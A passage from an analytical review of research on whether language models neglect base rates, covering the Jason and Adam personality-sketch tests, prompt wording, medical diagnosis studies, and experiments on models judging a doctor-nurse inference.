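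The human figures come from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and later replications that Koehler collected. Those experiments used base rates of 70% and 30%, so the correct ratio is 5.44 and the prior weight is log 2.02 / log 5.44, or 0.42. On this comparison, every model gave the base rate at least as much weight as people did when the description was useless. With the two stereotypical descriptions, only Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people, and only for the computer scientist. But in Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment the weight was about 0.12, which is close to GPT-4o's. Whether the models did worse than people therefore depends on which human experiments are included. The people also read different descriptions from the models.

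An average can also conceal large differences between judges. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, gave 151 people 240 quick problems of this kind. They found that 54% relied mainly on the stereotype, 17% mainly on the base rate, and 28% on a more even mixture. A model's 300 answers could vary in a similar way. Mistral Large averaged 50% for the useless description when a quarter of the professors were computer scientists. Its answers could all have been 50%, or half could have been 25% and half 75%.

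Bini and colleagues got a much more favourable result with three of the same models, classing all three models' answers about Jack the engineer as rational. The difference may be because their prompt showed both mixes of professions side by side, or because their standard for a rational answer, which they don't define for this question, was lenient. Written calculations are unlikely to explain it, since the answer format put the probability before the explanation. The Jason test is closer to ordinary use, where a person asks about one case without a second version to compare it with.

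### Indicate, compute

The original prompt asked GPT-4o to "indicate" the probability. When Li and Rui changed this word to "compute", the model worked through Bayes' rule step by step. Its answers for the stereotypical computer scientist went from 78% and 74% to 95% and 67%, and the odds ratio rose from 1.25 to 9.98. Keeping "indicate" but changing "probability" to "posterior probability" or "posterior" had much the same effect. Across the three changes and the two stereotypical descriptions, the prior weight ranged from 0.97 to 1.12.

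GPT-4o could therefore do the calculation all along, and it could also supply the missing likelihood ratio. Both of its computed answers imply that the description is about six times as common among computer scientists as among humanities scholars. If that figure is correct, base-rate neglect made the original answer of 74% 7 points too high when computer scientists were rare, and the original answer of 78% 17 points too low when they were common.

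The credulous error would be far larger for a rare claim. Suppose only one of 1,000 professors were a computer scientist. With a likelihood ratio of six, the correct answer would be 0.6%. If GPT-4o's prior weight stayed at 0.10, it would answer about 61%. This is an extrapolation, since the Jason test used no base rate below 25%, and GPT-4o might give more weight to a number as striking as one in 1,000. Still, a test with moderate base rates understates how harmful neglect can be.

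The three successful wordings all sound like exam questions, with terms such as "compute" and "posterior" that people seldom use when they ask whether somebody's story is true. Li and Rui tried the changes only on GPT-4o, so other models may need other cues. Still, the result suggests asking for a calculation in the prompt as well as stating the base rate. All the models in the Jason test were given the base rate, and most of them made little use of it.

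### The Adam test

The third test resembles the Tom W. study, in which psychology students guessed a stranger's field from a description. Here the description is of Adam, a graduate student in the United States in 2021. He is a quiet boy who likes puzzles, is curious about nature and plants, and has a deep love for animals. Li and Rui wrote the description to suggest agricultural and veterinary science, which is by far the smallest of the three fields they asked about, the others being computer science and business administration.

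In separate conversations, they asked five models for several things: each field's share of graduate students, the probability that Adam was in the field, and how similar he was to a typical student there. They also asked two questions meant to measure the strength of the evidence, namely how probable the sketch would be if Adam were in the field and if he were in a different one. When the questions named all three fields together, GPT-4o's average answers were:

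| GPT-4o's estimate | Agricultural and veterinary science | Computer science | Business administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of graduate students | 4% | 13% | 20% |
| Similarity to a typical student (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Probability that Adam is in the field | 62% | 24% | 9% |
| Probability of the sketch if he is | 75% | 39% | 14% |
| Probability of the sketch if he is in another field | 74% | 38% | 13% |

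All five models assigned probabilities that tended to rise with similarity and fall as the base rate rose. The correlation between probability and similarity ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, and the correlation between probability and base rate ranged from −0.88 to −0.95.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and Rui asked about each field alone, in pairs and all together, which gives four estimates per field and twelve points per correlation, but all twelve points come from only three fields and one sketch. A judge who ranked the three fields at random would match their order of similarity one time in six. The negative correlation with the base rates is also due in large part to the design, since the sketch fits the smallest field best and the largest field worst. Any judge who took the sketch to be strong evidence would produce that correlation, including one who followed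 Bayes' rule.

So the case for neglect depends on how strong the sketch is as evidence. Li and Rui argue that it is almost worthless by the models' own estimates. In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4o's figures for a field and for all other fields are nearly equal, so the likelihood ratios are close to 1. The probability of agricultural and veterinary science should then have stayed at about 4%.

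But the last two rows can't be the conditional probabilities they are supposed to be, because the overall probability of the sketch has to be the same whichever field one starts from. Starting from agriculture, it is 4% × 75% + 96% × 74%, or 74%. The same calculation gives 38% for computer science and 13% for business. The wording of the questions may be the cause. Li and Rui asked for the probability that the sketch "was about Adam" if he was in a given field, which is a strange thing to estimate. The answers for each field rise and fall with the similarity scores, so GPT-4o may instead have rated how well Adam fits the named field, even when the question was about the other fields.

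Even without those estimates, we can calculate how strong the evidence in the sketch would have to be. To raise the probability of agricultural and veterinary science from 4% to 62%, people like Adam would have to be about 39 times as common in that field as among all other graduate students. Many of those other students are in biology or nursing, which also attract people who are warm-hearted or interested in plants and animals, so 39 seems too high. A ratio of 10 would raise the probability to 29%. The models' answers were therefore probably too high, but we can't tell from the Adam test by how much. The Jason test avoids this problem because its comparison doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence.

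### Using models to rate resemblance

Language models are good at judging how well a description fits a group, and psychologists have started to use this ability. In a typical base-rate experiment, the researcher picks a trait that seems to suit one group, such as "nerdy" for programmers, and assumes that participants will agree. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives describes a typical member of each of 58 groups. They averaged 20 ratings for each pairing of adjective and group, then combined the results into 109,098 problems, each with two groups and one adjective.

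They then compared 100 of the ratings with ratings from 50 people in the United States and Canada. The correlation with the average human rating was 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4's ratings predicted one person's judgment about as well as the average rating from four or five other people did. When 151 people solved base-rate problems, the logarithm of the ratio between GPT-4's two ratings strongly predicted which group they chose.

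The ratings also exposed a flaw in earlier experiments on people. The stereotypes in 88 problems from those experiments varied greatly in strength. When a person is described as "loud" and might be a high school coach or a librarian, the fitted model predicts that 94% of participants will choose the coach. When a person is "helpful" and might be a consultant or an aerobics instructor, it predicts that only 51% will choose the consultant. Resisting a stereotype as weak as the second one is little evidence that a participant took base rates into account.

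Beucler and colleagues treat a rating of 80 as a likelihood of 0.8. If GPT-4o's similarity scores for Adam are treated the same way, multiplying each by the field's share gives 3.6 for agriculture (4 × 0.90), 7.5 for computer science and 5.2 for business. Adam should then be about twice as likely to study computer science as agriculture, but GPT-4o's answers favoured agriculture by more than two to one.

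This calculation is only a rough check, because a similarity score isn't a frequency. Beucler and colleagues told the models to report common stereotypes even when these were unfounded, and a scale from 0 to 1 may understate large differences. GPT-4o's preference for agriculture over computer science would be justified if people like Adam were about eight times as common among agricultural and veterinary students as among computer scientists, which is believable given his deep love of animals. The ratings are good estimates of what people find typical, but using them to judge an actual person would require evidence that the stereotype is accurate.

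### A base rate that changes inside the task

Li and Rui tried to correct GPT-4o's error in the Adam test by rewriting the question four times, each time putting more emphasis on Bayes' rule. The first three versions made little difference. Even when they asked it to compute the probability with the rule, GPT-4o mentioned the rule but kept judging by resemblance. Only the fourth version, in which they told it to estimate the base rate and the two likelihoods before combining them, produced a step-by-step calculation. With all three fields in the question, GPT-4o's probability for agricultural and veterinary science then fell from 62% to 39%.

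That was still high, partly because GPT-4o started from too high a base rate. It used figures between 10% and 30% in the calculation, though when asked separately it estimated the field's share of graduate students at 2% to 4%. Suppose it started from 20% and reached 39%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.6. Applying the same ratio to a base rate of 4% gives about 10%. In that example, the multiplication is correct and most of the error comes from the recalled base rate.

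This is an unusual failure to recall a missing base rate, because the model gives a steady figure in one conversation and a different one in another. The sketch may have influenced the recalled figure, in which case the calculation counts the sketch twice. GPT-4o may also have changed the reference class. By its own estimates, agriculture's share among students in only the three named fields is 11%, near the bottom of the range it used. Li and Rui didn't test either explanation.

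They recommend including base rates in prompts, because models often struggle to recall them. Someone who doesn't know the base rate can ask for it in a new conversation, without giving any details of the case, then state it in the main question and ask the model to calculate the answer. Their results with GPT-4o support each step, but they didn't try the whole procedure on Adam.

### Does preference training cause the neglect?

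Li and Rui end with a conjecture about where the two ways of judging come from. Developers usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns by minimising this quantity:

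loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows. Every comparison contains one preferred and one rejected answer. Li and Rui argue that such training carries no information about base rates and rewards attention to whatever distinguishes one answer from the other, a habit the chatbot then carries over into judging by resemblance. They attribute the correct calculations to a different part of training, in which models see many worked math exercises. This would explain why "compute" works, since it makes the question look like one of those exercises.

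The argument conflates two kinds of base rate: how often answers of a certain type are good, and how many professors are computer scientists. The loss leaves out the first, but it doesn't follow that a model trained this way will ignore the second. If the people comparing answers preferred those that used the base rate properly, the same loss would teach the model to use it. They might well prefer a confident answer based on a vivid description, but then the model's neglect of the base rate would come from their preferences rather than the loss formula.

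Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. Li and Rui used only models that had already gone through instruction tuning (training on example instructions and responses). Evidence from related biases is mixed. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models, but it studied three biases other than base-rate neglect. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky took two models and trained each on the other's instruction data as well as its own. Across 32 biases, models with the same initial training resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. This suggests that much of the pattern forms before tuning, although the experiment swapped instruction data, not preference pairs. A direct test would give the Jason prompts to the same model before and after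 preference training.

### Would newer models do better?

Every model in the Jason and Adam tests dates from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. There appears to be no published replication of either test on such models, so the prior weights in the table come from models that few people still use.

Reasoning models may do better on Jason. Changing "indicate" to "compute" worked by making GPT-4o calculate before it answered, and reasoning models often do that without a cue. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes DeepSeek taking 102 seconds and 2,786 words to solve a word problem. After many false starts, it tried Bayesian probability and reached the correct answer. This is only one example, though, and a word problem is more likely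 to prompt calculation than a personality sketch is.

More recent evidence suggests that the wording of a problem still matters. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight leading models on probability problems, with and without written reasoning. The models averaged 96% on standard exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones, and accuracy fell by more than 20% when familiar problems were disguised. Because these are general probability problems, the results don't measure how much weight models give base rates.

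The Adam test may be harder for reasoning models. A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to apply Bayes' rule, but GPT-4o was already applying it, and its error was to start from a base rate of 10% to 30% instead of 2% to 4%. A reasoning model that recalls the wrong base rate will get the wrong answer even if its calculation is correct, and the written steps may make that answer more convincing. A replication should therefore record the base rate the model uses in the task as well as its final answer, and compare that base rate with the one the model gives when it hasn't read about Adam.

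## Medical diagnosis: disease prevalence and where the cases come from

Nobody could say how far off GPT-4o was about Adam, because nobody had counted how many students in each field fit his description. In medicine, researchers have measured how common many diseases are and how often many tests give wrong results, so questions about a diagnosis often have a known answer.

The pre-test probability is the probability that a patient has a disease before the test result is known. It starts from the disease's prevalence, the share of comparable patients who have it, and accounts for what the doctor learned by talking to and examining the patient. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

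Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave 142 surgeons the example of a patient whose wrist hurts after a fall. The surgeon puts the chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, at 5%. A CT scan with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% then shows a possible fracture. If 100 such patients were scanned, 5 would have a fracture, and the scan would detect about 4 of them. It would also give a false positive for about 24 of the other 95. About 4 of the 28 positive scans would therefore be correct, so the probability of a fracture after a positive scan is about 15%.

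Only 11% of the surgeons chose the answer that put the probability near 15%. Another 54% chose the statement that a positive scan makes a fracture more likely but not certain, which is true but would also be true if the probability were 80%. The other 35% relied mostly or entirely on the scan.

Neglecting the base rate can also make a doctor too doubtful. In another question, the surgeon is 99% sure that a piece of bone has died, but a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity comes back negative. The probability that the bone is dead is still about 84%, but only 28% of the surgeons who answered called it high.

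Language models seem to handle questions about a single test result fairly well. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, found several human-like biases in models' medical advice, but no base-rate neglect when the models interpreted a positive viral screening test. Supplying the pre-test probability is a harder task.

### Next-word probabilities and pre-test probabilities

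A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the probability it gives to "yes" after a question about a disease might serve as an estimate of the probability of the disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, and the records of 660 patients at a large American medical center. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, affected 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat 16%, and congestive heart failure 11%.

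The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and obtained probabilities in three ways. They asked the model how likely the disease was and recorded the percentage it wrote. They also asked a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Finally, they trained a conventional statistical classifier on the model's internal numerical representation of the text. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier directly on the patients' records.

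They measured discrimination as how often a patient with the disease received a higher probability than a patient without it. Guessing would score 50%. The average score was 49.9% for the next-word probabilities and 50.9% for the written percentages, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was also poor. All the next-word probabilities fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, which is about 10 points too low for sepsis in this group and about 22 points too high for heart failure. A next-word probability is how likely a word is to come next in a text. It depends on the wording of the question and the model's training, and it need not match the proportion of patients who are ill.

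The written percentages could be even further off. Llama's average calibration error for heart failure was 77 percentage points, so its answers must have averaged at least 66% for a condition that 11% of the patients had. Adding each patient's sex to the description reduced the error to 1 point. A patient's sex can't be that informative about heart failure, so the lower error probably doesn't reflect better diagnosis. Answering 11% for every patient would give perfect calibration on this group without identifying who was ill.

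Missing base rates explain only part of these errors. Gao and colleagues didn't give the models the prevalence of each disease, while the comparison classifier had learned it from other patients in the same group. The models' training could hardly have supplied the fact that 43% of these patients had sepsis. This explains some of the poor calibration but not the poor ranking, because a wrong base rate for a disease raises or lowers every patient's probability without changing their order. The classifier trained on the models' internal numbers almost matched the comparison classifier on sepsis, so the models had represented useful information that their answers didn't reflect.

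Stronger models have done better at diagnosis, but not clearly at estimating probabilities. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of 70 difficult published cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4. On five primary care cases that asked for probabilities before and after a test, the two models performed about equally. o1-preview came closer to the published reference range only when the test was a stress test for heart disease.

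A model with no patient data to learn from has to get its base rates from text. Text alone can help a lot with exam questions. In *Counting Clues* (2025), a simple method that counts how often clinical terms and diagnoses appear together was about as accurate on them as language models trained on the same text. But how often a disease appears in print is a poor guide to how many patients have it, since doctors often write up a case because it is rare.

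### Telling a model that the case is a quiz

The journal *Radiology* runs a monthly quiz called "Diagnosis Please", in which readers diagnose a patient from a short history and some images. Experienced readers know that the answer is seldom an ordinary stroke. The right reference class for such a case is cases chosen for a quiz, whose base rates are very different from those of patients in a clinic.

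Suppose the images are ten times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one, and the common one affects 200 times as many patients. If we consider only these two diseases, a clinic patient with such images has about a 5% chance of having the rare one. If the quiz features both diseases equally often, the chance is 91%, even though the images and their likelihood ratio are the same.

Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested whether a model makes this adjustment. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the clinical histories and written captions, but not the images, from 322 consecutive quiz cases from 1998 to 2023, and asked it for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. They ran each case once under each of three prompts, in separate sessions at temperature 0.

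The basic prompt told the model to assume that it was a physician and mentioned no setting. The quiz prompt added that this was a quiz for diagnostic radiologists. It said that rare diseases, rare presentations of common diseases, recently established diseases and "educational mimickers" were more likely to come up, and that typical presentations of common diseases were less likely. The clinic prompt described the model as an experienced primary care physician examining a patient who had come to the clinic, which was false. The results were:

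| Prompt | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 186 of 322 (57.8%) | 209 of 322 (64.9%) |
| Quiz | 194 of 322 (60.2%) | 226 of 322 (70.2%) |
| Clinic | 170 of 322 (52.8%) | 193 of 322 (59.9%) |

Fukushima and colleagues compared the prompts with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. For the three diagnoses together, the quiz prompt did better than the basic one (p = 0.029) and the clinic prompt did worse (p = 0.027). For the first diagnosis alone, the clinic prompt again did significantly worse than the basic one (p = 0.032), but the gain from the quiz prompt could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The quiz and clinic prompts differed significantly on both measures (p < 0.001).

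The model did use the information, and individual cases suggest that its answers shifted in the right direction. One patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. With the basic and clinic prompts, the model's first answer was pelvic inflammatory disease, which is much more common. With the quiz prompt, its first answer was actinomycosis. In another case, the basic prompt produced the correct answer, a glomus tumor of the breast, which is rare. With the clinic prompt, fibroadenoma and breast cancer replaced it on the model's list.

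Fukushima and colleagues compare the harm from the clinic prompt to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A simpler explanation is that the model responded sensibly to a false statement, since giving more weight to common diseases would have been correct if the patients had come from a primary care clinic.

The study reports accuracy and not probabilities, so it can't show whether the model adjusted by the right amount. The prompts also changed more than the base rates. The clinic prompt had the model play a family doctor instead of a radiologist, which might have made it read captions less expertly. The quiz prompt came close to telling the model what kind of answer to give. A cleaner test would change only the source of the patients.

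An earlier study from the same Tokyo department makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one model or one quiz. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, gave 150 neuroradiology quiz cases to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without a note that common diseases were less likely to come up. The note raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 22.0% to 26.7% for GPT-4o and from 41.3% to 48.0% for Claude, though only Claude's gain was significant. In one case, however, both models listed the correct diagnosis (damage to the optic nerve from poor blood supply around the time of surgery) without the note but left it out with the note. Asari and colleagues suggest that the models dropped it because reduced blood supply is a common kind of problem.

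### The same symptoms with one added detail

The most direct test would be to give a model the same symptoms several times with a different stated prevalence each time, but no such study appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (Nadkarni and Omar, 2026), which kept the symptoms fixed and added one vivid detail, such as a recent trip or an unusual job, that pointed towards a less common disease. The study tested 22 models and compared them with 47 clinicians, including medical students, on 21 cases that both groups saw. Everyone had to choose the most probable of four diagnoses.

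| Group | Chose the common diagnosis, without the detail | Chose the common diagnosis, with it | Chose the suggested rarer disease, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 86.3% | 54.6% | 27.8% |
| All models | 90.9% | 12.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 39.0% | 59.4% |

The detail clearly affected the models far more than the clinicians, but it is less clear whether the models were wrong. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle aches for five days. The added detail, which suggests malaria, is that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. Nadkarni and Omar count a respiratory infection as the correct answer with or without the trip. But the trip puts him among people with a fever who have just been in Nigeria, and malaria is much more common in that group than among young men with a fever and a cough in general. A good doctor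 would test him for malaria even if a respiratory infection were still more likely.

Physicians on the study team checked that the suggested disease was never the most probable answer. The outside clinicians' answers give that judgment weaker support, since only 54.6% of them chose the intended diagnosis when the added detail was present. The intended diagnoses may be even more debatable in the other 79 of the 100 cases, which only the models saw. The published averages imply that the three strongest models chose the intended diagnosis in only about 56% of their answers to those cases, even without the added detail.

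Nadkarni and Omar also tried a prompt that told the models to prioritise base rates and not to treat details such as travel as decisive unless they materially changed the probability. Across all 100 cases with the detail, this prompt raised the three strongest models' accuracy from 44.7% to 68.5%, while a prompt that stressed rare and serious diseases lowered it to 23.5%. Instructions about what to expect also changed the answers a great deal in the quiz studies. However, the base-rate prompt nearly named the details the researchers had planted, and the same advice could be dangerous for a traveller who does have malaria. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may overstate how easily these models go wrong in ordinary use.

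Other studies contain clearer examples of models using the wrong reference class. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini correctly diagnosed a liver cyst caused by a tapeworm. When the researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, it switched to an abscess caused by an amoeba and cited the patient's language as a reason. The case mentioned no travel or migration, and the tapeworm disease also occurs in Spanish-speaking countries, so the language was very weak evidence for changing the diagnosis. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash never recommended the emergency room when the researchers described a set of worrying neurological symptoms in Japanese. The paper attributes this to the model assuming that the patient was in Japan, where people usually go to a clinic first. That assumption would be wrong for some Japanese speakers, such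 as a tourist in Chicago.

### What benchmark scores reward

Researchers have used difficult published cases to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. These cases show whether a system can recognize rare diseases, but a system can also score higher on them by ignoring how rare the diseases are.

Suppose the suggestive images occur in 80% of patients with the rare disease described earlier and 8% of those with the common one. One system diagnoses the rare disease whenever it sees these images, and another always diagnoses the common disease. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each disease, the first system scores 86% and the second 50%. In a clinic where the common disease is 200 times as frequent, the first scores 92% and the second 99.5%. About 95% of the first system's rare diagnoses would be wrong there, but the second system would miss every patient with the rare disease. A better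 system would estimate that a patient with these images has about a 5% chance of having the rare disease, and decide whether that justifies another test.

Brodeur and colleagues used a common scoring method that adds to the problem: it gives credit when the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list. Unless the list's length is limited, adding a rare disease can only help the score, but in a hospital each extra suggestion may lead to tests and worry.

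A weak result on rare diseases is not always a fault in the model. *MoBayes* (2026) divides 49 diseases into three groups by prevalence and finds that a language model working alone does much worse on the rarest group. The paper attributes this to the model favouring diseases that appear often in its training text. That may be so, but even a perfect diagnostician who used clinic base rates would miss rare diseases more often than common ones when the symptoms were ambiguous. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the model's probabilities with the diseases' actual prevalence.

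Testing on real patients avoids some of these problems. Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1 on 79 randomly selected patients who had been admitted from a Boston emergency room to a hospital ward or intensive care. Given only the notes from the first assessment, o1 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of them, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. So the model also did well on cases that weren't chosen for their difficulty. But these patients were all ill enough to be admitted, so the result is weak evidence of how o1 would perform in a family doctor's practice, where serious disease is much less common.

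The quiz studies also complicate comparisons between models. Claude's score on identical cases varied by about 10 points depending on what the prompt said about their source. If a benchmark doesn't state the source, one model may outscore another simply because it treats the cases as quiz cases. Benchmark designers could state where the cases come from and report results separately for consecutive patients and for cases chosen for being unusual. A doctor who consults a model can likewise say whether the patient walked into a local clinic or came to a specialist after several other doctors had failed to find the cause.

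## The doctor and nurse problem: using a base rate and condemning someone who does

Few people object when a doctor estimates a patient's risk from how common a disease is among similar patients, but they react differently when the group is women and the question is who holds a prestigious job. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. They asked which was more likely to be a doctor, and 93% said the two were equally likely.

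Under Bayes' rule, the man is more likely to be a doctor because about two thirds of American doctors are men and some people who perform surgery aren't doctors (nurses can remove skin cancers, for example). The participants then read that an invented Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.28, well below the midpoint of 4.

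Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated this work with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in five experiments with 48 conditions and more than 5,000 trials. They conclude that the models reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires but condemn people who do the same. They have strong evidence for the condemnation but weak evidence that the models reason this way.

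### Estimating who is the doctor

In the first experiment, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It then learns that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. These percentages give a likelihood ratio, so the researchers could calculate what each session's second estimate should have been. They ran 420 sessions with each model and compared the results with those of 294 of Cao and colleagues' participants.

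| Judge | Prior that the man is the doctor | Put nurses who operate at 0% | Chance that the man is the doctor if he operated | Chance that the woman is the doctor if she operated | Correct answers from the judge's own estimates (man, woman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 35% of the time | 86% | 78% | 88%, 72% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100%, 100% |

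People's answers were fairly close to what their own estimates implied. But their answers for the man and the woman differed by 8 points, when they should have differed by about 16, so they may have given the base rate too little weight.

We can learn much less from the models' answers. If no nurse ever performs surgery, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and anyone who has operated is certainly the doctor, whatever the prior. A judge with a prior weight of 1 and a judge who ignores base rates would both answer 100%, so answers close to 100% can't show that a model used the base rate. Claude gave the woman a slightly higher chance than the man, although it had initially favoured the man.

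An estimate that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery is probably too low, but a more realistic figure would barely separate the correct answers. Suppose 30% of doctors and 0.1% of nurses perform surgery, and the prior probability of being a doctor is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman. The probability that the person who performs surgery is a doctor is then 99.9% for the man and 99.2% for the woman. The models' answers were reasonable, but the problem can't measure how much weight they give the priors, because very different priors lead to nearly the same answer.

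Vitali and Banaji tested only the surgery version, but Cao and colleagues had a more useful one, in which the man or woman had given cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Doctors and nurses both do this, so the answer should stay near the prior, as with the useless description of Jason, and a model that neglects base rates would answer about 50%.

The priors are also doubtful. They are close to the share of doctors who are men, but the nurse's sex matters too. If two thirds of doctors are men and roughly seven in eight nurses are women, as in the United States, then in doctor-nurse pairs with one man and one woman, the man is the doctor about 93% of the time. Both people and models seem to have used doctors as the reference class when they should have used doctor-nurse pairs.

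A later experiment replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control. The models did favour the man this time. GPT-4o averaged 98% for a man and 92% for a woman, and Claude 99% and 95%. Yet almost every session again implied an infinite likelihood ratio, so by the models' own figures both answers should have been 100%. If we ignore those figures and assume the evidence was equally strong for both sexes, the answers imply a prior weight of about 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Claude. These weights are fragile because the answers are close to 100%. If Claude's average for the man were one point lower, its prior weight would halve.

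### The effect of question order

In half the sessions, the researchers asked about doctors and nurses in general before asking about the particular man and woman. They reversed the order in the other half. When the general questions came first, Claude's median prior for the man was 71%, and all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When they came last, its median prior was 50% and its median final answer was 95%. In the airline version, GPT-4o's median prior was 95% in one order and 80% in the other (odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1).

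People's answers also depended on the order of the questions in the hospital version, though less than Claude's did. Order had no detectable effect on people's answers in the airline version. The base rate a model states may therefore depend on what it has just been asked. A fresh conversation removes that influence but doesn't guarantee a better figure, since Claude gave its 50% when it estimated the prior first.

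### Rating Person X

The other four experiments include Person X. One repeats the original surgery question, and another replaces surgery with carving a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete. A third adds a small sum of money to share with Person X. In the fourth, the model solves the airline problem, answers some trivia questions and then rates Person X's statement about the doctor, all in one conversation. The table gives the average rating and, in brackets, how often the judge had just said that the man and woman were equally likely to hold the job.

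| Person X's claim | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man more likely to be a doctor | 2.28 (93%) | 1.81 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Man more likely to be a butcher | 3.48 (64%) | 2.85 (96%) | 1.06 (100%) |
| Man more likely to be a firefighter | 3.54 (60%) | 2.50 (100%) | 2.39 (39%) |
| Man more likely to be a construction worker | 3.82 (59%) | 3.58 (56%) | 1.54 (99%) |
| Doctor, with money to share | 2.49 (91%) | 2.76 (almost 100%) | 1.01 (100%) |
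| Doctor, after the airline problem | 3.29 (79%) | 2.15 (100%) | 1.01 (100%) |

Claude judged most harshly in every row. With 30 imaginary cents to share, it always gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 14 and 15 cents respectively, so its disapproval barely affected how much it gave. People, who had real money, gave about 4 and 10 cents.

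Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be harsher because Anthropic trains it on an explicit set of principles. Claude was harsher, but two models can differ for many reasons, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of this training.

Solving the airline problem first seems to have made people more tolerant. Their average rating of the claim about doctors was a point higher than in the original experiment, and fewer of them said that the man and woman were equally likely. The models' ratings hardly changed.

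### Hypocrisy or a reasonable inference?

Vitali and Banaji call the models' behaviour hypocrisy because a model favours a man in one problem and condemns Person X for doing the same in another. Cao and colleagues found the same conflict in people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics*, Cao interpreted this as a sign that people are further from their values than we might think.

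The charge against the models is weakest in the doctor case. A judge who believes that nurses never perform surgery should conclude that the man and the woman are both doctors. Then "equally likely" is correct and Person X is wrong, so a low accuracy rating for Person X is consistent with that belief.

The firefighter question is a better test because many people who put out fires aren't firefighters. In 61% of these sessions, Claude itself said that the man was more likely. Its ratings for fairness and justness still averaged 1.87 across all the sessions. Even if it gave the lowest possible rating whenever it disagreed with Person X, its average when it agreed was at most 2.4. Claude therefore rated a statement as unfair after endorsing it. It may not have thought the statement was inaccurate, since the same calculation for accuracy and intelligence allows an average of up to 4.1.

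Finding a statement true but unfair isn't necessarily a contradiction. GPT-4o similarly gave the construction worker average ratings of 4.2 for accuracy and intelligence but 3.0 for fairness and justness.

Cao and colleagues also suggest that people who condemn Person X could themselves be using Bayesian reasoning. A sexist and a feminist statistician might both say what Person X said, so a listener has to judge which is more likely. Suppose one person in five is prejudiced against women, and 60% of prejudiced people would make such a remark, compared with 5% of everyone else. Someone who makes the remark then has a 75% chance of being prejudiced. A listener who therefore concludes that Person X is probably prejudiced is using a base rate about people who talk like Person X.

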